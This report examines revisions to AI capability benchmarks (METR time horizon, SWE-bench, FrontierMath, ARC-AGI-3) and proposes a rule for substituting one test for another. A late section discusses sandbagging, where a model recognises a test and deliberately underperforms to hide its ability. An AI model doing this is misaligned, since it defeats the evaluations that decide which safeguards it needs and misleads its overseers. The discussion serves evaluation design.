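METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI models can do on their own, reports its results as a "time horizon". It measures or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model should succeed half the time.

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the original version of Time Horizon with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring contained errors or a model could easily earn the points without doing the work. The set grew from 170 tasks to 228, of which 102 were unchanged. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. METR also switched from its own testing software, Vivaria,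 to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

Changing the tasks and the software together makes it hard to know which change affected a score. METR therefore also ran five models on the old tasks with the new software. The table gives time horizons in minutes for three of those models.

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|
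| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 |

The result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, because the new tasks raised it by 19% while the new software lowered it by 7%. Some of each change is due to chance, because a model doesn't succeed at the same tasks in every run. But two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly better with the old software.

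Re-estimating earlier models' time horizons is a good way to introduce a revised test, but METR did this for only 14 of the 33 models that had a time horizon under the first version. Some of the others were no longer available to run on the new tasks, which is the same problem that a discontinued skin tissue causes in toxicity testing.

The changes were also uneven. Time horizon estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so no single factor could convert old results to new ones. Progress now looks faster because the estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones. Among models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days under the first version of the test and every 131 days under the second. At those rates, a tenfold increase takes about 18 months under the first version and 14 months under the second.

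METR was reassured that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the old interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than 21 hours. The new estimate for one of the two GPT-4 versions fell outside its old interval.

### METR's correction to the calculation

METR made a different kind of revision on 3 March. It calculates time horizons by fitting this curve to each model's successes and failures:

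p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, a model should succeed at half of 12-hour tasks and 80% of three-hour tasks.

The software was supposed to find the values of h and β that best fitted the results. By mistake it also penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. The curve for a strong model then fell to 50% at too long a task length, so its time horizon came out too high. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

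This revision reduced comparability far less than the new tasks did, because METR could apply the corrected calculation to results it already had. ECVAM had done much the same when it reclassified EPISKIN's results under the new definition of an irritant. Readers only have to avoid comparing a figure from before March, such as the 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a later one.

In a post that month about the remaining uncertainties, METR (2026) showed how much a model's estimated time horizon depends on the choice of curve. Its analyst changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the results, the estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the curve no longer had to be flat enough to allow for a few odd failures on easy tasks.

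The choice of tasks matters even more. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, and excluding them lowers the same model's time horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few AI research engineering tasks, which the model is unusually good at. Such a drop could also be a sign of leaked answers, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks.

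In a progress report for February, METR (2026) already described the new version's expanded set as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The warning appears on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps both versions of the results.

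### SWE-bench Verified and its faulty replacement

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair software. Each task consists of a real bug report or request and the code from before programmers dealt with it. Hidden tests check the model's changes. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, created the set in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and keeping 500.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests were too strict. In one task, for example, they required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the instructions, so a correct repair that used another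 name would fail.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the set. If no model could solve these without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%.

Some models had prior information about the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three could reproduce details of some of them. Gemini could reproduce a task's description and official fix from its identification number alone. Because strict tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, a total score can look plausible even when both problems are present.

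OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Its announcement did not include results for the same models on both tests, so readers could not use it to convert old scores into new ones. OpenAI checked the new test for leaked answers and found fewer and milder cases than in the old one, but it did not report a comparable audit of the tasks.

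That audit followed in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with human supervision found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while a separate review by experienced engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

By then the best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Solving every sound task would give a score of only about 70%, so at least ten percentage points must have come from broken ones. A model can pass some broken tasks because their hidden tests check so little that an incomplete repair passes.

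OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a retraction. But it recommended the replacement before auditing the tasks, whereas a developer of a similar toxicity test has to supply the evidence before the OECD adopts the test. Developers who took OpenAI's advice in February switched to a test that it no longer recommended five months later.

### FrontierMath after the corrections

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, revised its FrontierMath test differently because it could keep most of the problems and correct them. The test consists of original mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, which can take a specialist hours or days to solve. OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

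Epoch AI once knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of FrontierMath problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate of the error rate. In May 2026, a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the version released on 12 June, which corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%.

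The corrections greatly change what a score means. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest group. If each of those errors caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the old version, and a model that scored 60% could have been close to the maximum without anyone knowing.

Epoch kept the old version of FrontierMath available and ran a selection of notable models on the new one. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose while the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar. The stable ranking is good evidence that the old test could distinguish strong models from weak ones. However, scores from the two versions aren't interchangeable, and plotting them on one chart would make the corrections look like improvements in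 the models.

In 2025, Epoch scored OpenAI's o3 at about 10%, well below the figure OpenAI had announced the previous December. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* pointed out that both the model and the set of problems had changed between the two tests, so it was impossible to tell from the scores which change caused the gap.

Scores on the corrected version soon neared the maximum too. In September, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 98% on Tier 4. Epoch has since introduced a far harder test, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

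This design removes one way that tests deteriorate, because a test without an answer key can't contain wrong answers. Solutions can still enter training data once somebody publishes them, so Epoch AI lists each solution, whoever found it, and compares its date with each model's training cutoff. By late October, 17 problems had been solved, all too late for the tested models to have learned the answers in training. But the two mathematics tests have no problems in common, so GPT-6 Astra's scores of 98% and 3% show little more than that the second test is much harder.

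### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

The harness can also change while the tasks stay the same. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. A model must work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize gave every model the same plain harness. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize wanted to measure the intelligence of the model rather than that of the engineers who build software around it. This was reasonable because, with a harness handmade for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

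OpenAI objected that the plain harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising the older messages raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. These are general memory features that OpenAI uses in its own products, so the worry about solutions tailored to one game applies to them much less.

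When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with its Standard harness and with a "Provider Adapter" that uses such features. The table shows results for four of the six reasoning levels, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. The figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning level | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
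| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning levels. At the same reasoning level, changing the harness changed the score by 36 to 81 percentage points. Exposure time had a similar effect on results with the Skin² tissue. A standard that specified the tasks but not the harness would do little to standardize the test.

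The new harness also brought scores close to the maximum on the first day. The reasoning level still has a large effect on scores with the Standard harness, but every level scores above 96% with the Provider Adapter, which leaves little room to measure improvement in later models.

ARC Prize now reports both results and labels them, which preserves the comparison with older models as long as people read the labels. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, describes how many outlets, including TNW, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over Sol.

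### Revisions to tests of dangerous capabilities

Tests of dangerous capabilities become less useful in the same ways as other capability tests, but errors in them have more serious consequences. METR's tasks include cybersecurity, and METR prioritizes measurements that help assess the risks of AI systems acting on their own. The move to Time Horizon 1.1 therefore revised a dangerous-capability test as well. But METR's announcement gives each model a single figure across all tasks, so readers can't tell whether the cybersecurity results rose or fell.

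OpenAI also considers coding results under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. A task that rejects correct solutions resembles a toxicity test with low sensitivity, because it can make a dangerous model look safe. Leaked answers can make a model look more dangerous than it is, which may lead to needless precautions.

Published scores on an AI capability test can change substantially without any change to the test. According to TNW, OpenAI altered five figures in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra after publishing it, including the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, which rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell, and the company said it was looking into changing the score back.

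Either figure could be right, depending on the purpose. A customer needs to know what the product on sale can do, while a safety assessment should use the strongest setting that anyone could obtain, including the developer's own staff. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so that test has reached its ceiling too. A perfect score shows that the model can do everything in the test, but not how much more it can do.

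### Version numbers and testing policies

Epoch AI comes closest to a versioning rule in how it runs SWE-bench Verified. The change log in its *SWE-bench Verified* numbers revisions like software releases. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded the harness, the computing environment and the limits on how much text a model may process, and called the result version 2.0.0. It retested key models, which scored significantly better, and its main chart now leaves out all earlier results. Epoch did not retest models after three smaller changes, numbered 2.0.1 to 2.0.3, because it did not expect them to affect existing scores.

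OECD Guidance Document 34 makes this distinction between major and minor changes, and Epoch also makes it case by case. The weak point is the word "expect", because a small change can matter more than its author thinks, as OpenAI's two memory settings did. The only way to find out is to run a few models before and after the change.

Epoch did check the effect of another choice, leaving out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers. It calculated that this would move GPT-5 Mini's score on another ranking from 59.9% to 59.8%. This is reassuring, but the calculation covers only one model, and Epoch acknowledges that the effect could in theory be as large as 3.2 percentage points.

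ARC Prize has a published testing policy, which three outside academics review. ARC Prize plans a new version of its benchmark about once a year, partly because each round of testing exposes the unpublished tasks to the companies whose models it tests. It verifies an outside team's score only if the results on the public and unpublished tasks agree to within 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

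These limits resemble the target values in a performance standard, but they apply to two sets of tasks within one version and don't show whether a new version agrees with the old one. A margin of 15 points is also too wide to be useful when scores are low. A system that scored 5% on the unpublished games and 18% on the public ones would pass, even though the second score is more than three times the first.

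ARC Prize doesn't always follow its policy either, which caps the cost of a run on the unpublished tasks at $10,000. All twelve GPT-6 Astra results it published cost more than that, and the cheapest cost about $17,000. The policy doesn't provide for exceptions, though this one may have been sensible for such an important model.

Neither Epoch's log nor ARC Prize's policy specifies in advance which changes require new tests, how many models to run on both versions, or how closely the results must agree. TNW reports that Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a training data supplier, has suggested the more modest norm that a company revising a published score should state what changed.

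## What a substitution rule for AI tests would require

No standards body or AI institute appears to have published a rule for when one AI capability test may replace another. Their guidance mostly covers how to run tests and report the results. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted a guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, and took comments on it until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A later NIST draft gives organisations a method for building their own customised tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). If many organisations use it, there will be even more tests whose results can't be compared.

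Applying the toxicologists' rule to AI therefore requires a lot of inference, and nobody seems to have tried it on a test of dangerous capabilities.

### Translating the three parts

The pairings in this table are an inference from how the two fields work, not a published proposal.

| Toxicity testing | AI capability testing |
|---|---|
| Test method: tissue, protocol, measurement and prediction model | Tasks, harness, scoring and the threshold that turns a score into a verdict |
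| Reference chemicals | Reference models of known capability |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Share of models above and below the threshold that the new test places correctly |
| Within-laboratory reproducibility | Agreement between repeated runs by one evaluator |
| Between-laboratory reproducibility | Agreement between different evaluators |

The AI counterparts of reference chemicals are models, because models are what a benchmark classifies. The questions are part of the test, like the tissue and the dye in a toxicity test. Similar questions are therefore not enough to show that a new benchmark is equivalent to an old one, and a developer has to run the same models on both.

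The test method also includes more than the questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) offers advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It defines an evaluation protocol as the full set of procedures, including which items to use and how to format the prompts, query the model and score its output. Changing any of these can change the result, as happened with the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses.

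The essential components would specify which parts a new test must keep. The International Network recommends always scoring outputs in a comparable way, but it allows prompts and settings to differ between models if the aim is to find out what each model can do. A standard for dangerous capabilities could likewise fix the scoring criteria, the tools available to the model and the minimum effort evaluators put into getting its best performance, while leaving the wording of the prompts open. This resembles the corrosion standard, which fixes how much of a substance the technician applies but lets developers choose the exposure time.

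It would also make sense to require controls in every run, such as giving the scoring software a few answers known to be right and a few known to be wrong. The faulty hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified would have been easier to find if someone had routinely tried several correct repairs on each task.

The list of reference models should give each model's exact version, provider and reasoning level, much as a list of reference chemicals specifies purity. The International Network warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one has compressed it to save money.

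### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A company has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 60% or more on a biology test. The test has 200 multiple-choice questions about why laboratory experiments fail, and many of them have leaked. The replacement test has 150 unpublished questions that require written answers, which another AI model marks. The replacement's developer has set the new threshold at 45%, using models that won't take part in the comparison.

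An independent body chooses twelve reference models from several companies. Six are above the old threshold and six below it, according to results from before the leak and a separate assessment by biologists. Evaluator A gives each model the new test three times, and evaluator B gives it once. Before they start, everyone agrees on this pass rule:

- Going by the majority of A's three runs, the new test must place all six stronger models above its threshold and at least five of the six weaker ones below it.
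- A's three runs must give the same verdict for at least 11 of the 12 models.
- A and B must reach the same verdict for at least 11 of the 12 models.

The rule is stricter about the stronger models because missing one could leave a dangerous model without safeguards. The table gives the percentage scores of the six models closest to the threshold. The other six get the expected verdict every time.

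| Model | Known status | Old test | New test, evaluator A | New test, evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Above | 72 | 57, 55, 58 | 56 |
| E | Above | 66 | 50, 48, 51 | 49 |
| F | Above | 62 | 46, 43, 47 | 44 |
| G | Below | 58 | 47, 48, 46 | 47 |
| H | Below | 55 | 40, 42, 41 | 41 |
| I | Below | 47 | 35, 33, 36 | 34 |

The new test narrowly passes. It places all six stronger models above the threshold, although F exceeds it in only two of three runs. G is a false positive. F is also the only model whose results vary between runs and the only one on which the evaluators disagree. If the rule had used B's results instead of A's, the test would have missed F and failed.

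A borderline range would reduce this problem. The company could treat any model that scores between 43% and 48% as above the threshold until further testing. As with EpiSensA, the parties should decide before the study how to count borderline results.

The reviewers should also find out why G did better than expected. G may be more capable in biology than the multiple-choice test could detect, or the AI marker may score long answers too highly. The reviewers have an advantage over toxicologists here because they can read everything G wrote.

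Even a clear pass would leave considerable doubt. By the same calculation as for chemicals, six correct results out of six are compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%. Models from the same company may also share strengths and weaknesses, so twelve models can provide less evidence than twelve independent ones would.

A test that measures something other than biology might also pass. Models that are good at biology are usually good at mathematics too, so a mathematics test with a well-chosen threshold might sort these twelve models correctly. The reference set should therefore include some models whose skill in biology doesn't match their general ability, such as a strong model trained without biology papers or a small one trained mostly on them. Checking the essential components also guards against this problem, because a reviewer would see that the questions test mathematics.

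### What test equating adds

Exam boards have a similar problem each year, because the new questions may be harder than last year's. They use test equating, a statistical method for converting scores on one version of a test into comparable scores on another. The two versions often share some questions, called anchor items. Suppose this year's candidates do as well as last year's on the shared questions but worse on the rest. The two groups are probably equally able and the new paper harder, so the board can adjust the scores.

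Many boards use item response theory for this. In one common version, the chance that a candidate answers a question correctly is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a, the discrimination, sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. A candidate whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance if a is 1 and a 95% chance if a is 3, so the question with the higher discrimination separates the two candidates much better. METR's time horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the task's length as the difficulty and the logarithm of the model's time horizon as the ability.

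The scale has no natural zero, so two separate analyses can give the same question different difficulties. If the shared questions have an average difficulty of 0.2 in the old analysis and 0.7 in the new one, and the scales otherwise match, the board subtracts 0.5 from every difficulty and ability in the new analysis. Scores from both papers are then on the same scale.

The method also works for AI tests, but the shared questions must stay secret longer than the others. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that the first and second versions of a widely used ranking by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, are not comparable. One benchmark, BIG-Bench, is partly comparable across the two versions and might have linked them.

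The alternative is to give both tests to the same test takers. A person would be tired by the second test and might have learned something from the first, but a model avoids these problems as long as it keeps no memory between tests. Reference models can therefore be used to link the two tests in place of anchor items.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked tests in this way on a large scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of all the possible combinations. They left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models do little to connect the tests. Their formula treats each benchmark as if it were one question:

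score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how steeply scores rise with capability. Giving WinoGrande, an older and easier benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 fixes the scale. On this scale, GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The formula can convert the threshold in the biology example. Suppose the old test has a difficulty of 2.0 and the new one 2.3, both with a slope of 2. A model that scores 60% on the old test has a capability of about 2.2, and its expected score on the new test is 45%. An evaluator who kept the 60% threshold would have missed models D, E and F.

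Equating also reveals differences that a comparison of verdicts hides. G counted as an error, but its score of about 47% on the new test was close to the 43% that the formula predicts from its old score of 58%. Conversely, a strong model could score 20 points below its prediction without changing its verdict, even though the gap might be a sign that the new test measures something different.

However, equating assumes that the tests measure much the same thing, so it can't establish that they do. Ho and colleagues represent each model's capability by a single number, which they acknowledge is a simplification. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula's predictions had an average R² of 0.71. This is good enough to study general trends, but it supports the worry that a mathematics test could be accepted in place of a biology test. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted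 on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, so a conversion based mainly on one company's models could be wrong for another's.

Item response theory can also give inaccurate results when questions depend on one another. The theory usually assumes that questions are independent, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that this assumption can be more doubtful for some AI benchmarks. If ten questions require the same fact, a model that lacks it may get all ten wrong, so the test provides less information than ten independent questions would.

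Still, the theory helps in designing a replacement. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that a question is most informative about models whose ability is close to its difficulty. A test of whether a model has crossed a threshold should therefore have most of its questions at difficulties near that threshold, rather than spread evenly from easy to hard.

Choosing informative questions can also make it easier to run many reference models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that about ten well-chosen questions were enough for several of them. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports savings of about 99% on some benchmarks, but smaller savings where the questions separated models about equally well. But a shortened test is itself a changed test,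 so somebody would first have to compare it with the full version.

### A proposed rule for AI markers

The closest thing to a published substitution rule covers only the scoring. Many tests use an AI model to mark written answers, and its provider may replace it with a newer version. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, propose trying each new marker on a fixed set of examples, which takes about 200 queries, before it scores anything that matters. Their rule has three outcomes:

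| What the comparison shows | What to do |
|---|---|
| More than half the examples get the same score, or the marker barely separates good ones from flawed ones | Don't use the new marker |
| The old and new markers rank the examples less consistently than either does when it scores them twice | Score everything again, or keep the old marker |
| More than 10% of verdicts at the cutoff differ, but neither of the above applies | Convert the scores |

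The rule was developed using machine learning research proposals rather than biology answers. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, it gave the same score to 93% of 300 proposals. It still wrote a different, relevant comment on each one, so someone reading the comments might not have noticed a problem.

The results also give reason for caution about equating. The new version of Google's Gemma scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher than the old version did, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount could not have corrected its scores. Even when Zhang and Yang fitted a conversion formula to all 220 proposals, it explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed, both for Gemma and for another model, Qwen.

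Zhang and Yang set the limits after seeing some of their results, as Epi2SensA's managers may have done with the two-gene rule. But they then froze the limits and tested them on two later pairs of models. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 12.5% of verdicts changed on the 48 examples, so the rule required converting the scores. On the larger pool, 33% changed, so the short set was enough to detect the problem but greatly understated it. Conversion reduced the 33% to 19%, still almost twice the limit.

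### When there is no validated test to resemble

EPISKIN's validators could compare its results with those from rabbits, but few tests of dangerous AI capabilities have similar reference results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that good results on written or computer-based tasks may not predict success in a laboratory. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a framework for such tests, defines dangerous capability as a model's potential to help someone cause harm. Whether harm follows also depends on the user and the safeguards around the model.

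If nobody has validated the old biology test, a new one that agrees with it may repeat its mistakes. This objection is strong, and the best available trial shows how hard it is to overcome. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Using harmless materials, the participants worked on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

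| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for cell culture came close. A later analysis of all five tasks combined estimated that people with AI models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues had chosen these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks, but the models did not give beginners a large benefit.

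But the trial can't rule out an important benefit either. The planners expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also provides little evidence about experts, who may be better at asking the right questions and spotting wrong answers.

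The trial ran for eight weeks in a biosafety laboratory, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of more than 22,000 paid hours. The trial produced one result for the models as a group, with no separate result for each. Testing twelve reference models separately, with groups of the same size and one shared internet-only group, would need about 1,000 people.

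The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The organisers added two newer models that came out during the trial. The results were published six months after the trial ended, and Hong and colleagues warn against using these results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

Without such trials, a substitution rule can still show that a new test gives the same verdicts as the old one, so that a company can't escape its promised safeguards by switching tests. But it can't show that the original threshold was in the right place. By analogy with EPISKIN, it would be reasonable to fund trials of one test for each major hazard and compare later tests with that one. If nobody has run those trials, evaluators should describe a replacement as consistent with its predecessor, not as validated.

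### Keeping reference models useful

New models eventually outperform every model on the list. This matters less if the test only has to show whether a model has crossed one threshold, because models on either side of that threshold stay relevant however capable later models become. But companies usually also have higher thresholds that no model has crossed at first. Until one does, reviewers have no positive examples and can't measure the new test's sensitivity.

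One possible substitute is to give the test to human experts, who should pass it. Another is to imitate a stronger model by giving a weaker one part of each solution. Neither is ideal, because future models may succeed and fail differently from either. The comparison should therefore be provisional until a real model crosses the threshold.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes using a panel of reference models to place questions on a common scale of difficulty. When a new model is outside the panel's range, the method generates questions near the limit of that model's ability and adds them to the scale. This keeps the scale useful, but it is least certain at its upper end. Ho and colleagues think their own formula overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

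Reference models can also become unavailable, as METR found when it tried to run older models on its new tasks. During the work for *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of AI models that mark essays, a provider restricted access to an older version. The study also found that model upgrades shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. It recommends using a fixed model version and regularly rescoring the same set of essays. A set of 20 essays was enough to catch four of the five shifts.

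Models whose weights anyone can download are safer choices, because evaluators can keep their own copies. Zhang and Yang used such models for their main comparisons. But the most capable models are often available only through their developers, so a list of downloadable models may have too few above the threshold. Developers could agree to keep certain retired models running for approved evaluators, or deposit copies with a government institute. Evaluators should also save every answer, so that they can apply a new scoring method to the answers of a model that no longer exists, although they couldn't ask it new questions.

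### Models that recognise or have seen the test

Unlike chemicals, AI models may detect that they are being tested. The International Network warns that a model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, without mentioning any suspicion. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that models may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

Sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, could defeat a substitution rule if the reference models are older and worse at recognising tests. If the new biology test looks more artificial than the old one, the twelve reference models might score as expected while a newer model recognises the test and hides its ability. Including recent models in the comparison would help, as would presenting the same questions in more and less realistic settings. Evaluators could also look for models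 that miss easy questions but answer hard ones correctly, which item response theory treats as unlikely. This check would still miss a model that underperformed consistently, so passing a substitution rule shouldn't count as evidence that the test resists sandbagging.

Training on the test is a more familiar risk, and it takes two forms. In the first, developers train their models on the test questions, deliberately or not. Keeping the questions secret is the obvious remedy. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new NIST programme that will test models on data they can't have seen, beginning with models that process images as well as text.

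The second is that the developer of a new test adjusts it until the reference models come out right, much as Sterlab developed Skin+ on all 20 reference chemicals. AI testers have an advantage here, because they can publish the list of reference models without affecting the models. A company can't retrain a copy that an evaluator has already stored. The listed models only have to be kept out of the test's development. The International Network similarly recommends adjusting prompts and settings on one set of questions and reporting results from a separate set, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. For reference models, this would mean setting the threshold with one group and checking it with another, preferably one that an independent body has drawn from a larger pool.

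### Changed models and the EU code of practice

The European Union already has a rule that resembles a performance standard, but it applies to changed models rather than changed tests. It is part of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

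According to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions:

- The company doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on light-weight benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities. The company may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
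- The company knows of no other difference, and has no other reason to believe, that would point to a material increase in risk.

The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter came out or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The company must also know enough about how the reference model works and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model that qualifies is exempt from independent external evaluation for that risk, and the company does not have to publish a summary of its safety report.

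The closest equivalent to the EU rule in toxicology is "read-across", in which scientists predict a chemical's hazard from data on similar chemicals. The rule resembles a performance standard in having a reference, a definition of similarity and a short comparison. But a performance standard uses the same chemicals to check whether a new test classifies them correctly, whereas the EU rule uses the same tests to check whether a new model is more dangerous than an old one. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison as the EU rule, and reports that the new model performed at or below the level of similar open models on tests of chemical and biological risk. That result doesn't show whether a different set of tests would have agreed.

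The EU rule depends on stable tests, so regulators have a practical reason to want a substitution rule as well. Suppose a reference model answered 52 of 100 questions correctly. The evaluators later remove 20 questions that are impossible to answer correctly, and a new model scores 60% on the remaining 80. The new model seems more capable than the reference model, but the reference model's 52 correct answers would now give it 65%. If the evaluators had instead replaced the easy questions with harder ones, a more dangerous model could have seemed safer than the reference. The company should therefore run both models on the same version of the test, which it can do only if the reference model is still available.

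The EU code also gives a company six months, if its reference model loses its status as a reference, to find another suitable one or complete the assessments it had skipped. Guidance Document 34 sets no such deadline for toxicity tests. A substitution rule for AI tests could include one. If evaluators found a serious fault in a reference test, the developers of every test accepted by comparison with it would have six months to compare their tests with a sound one.
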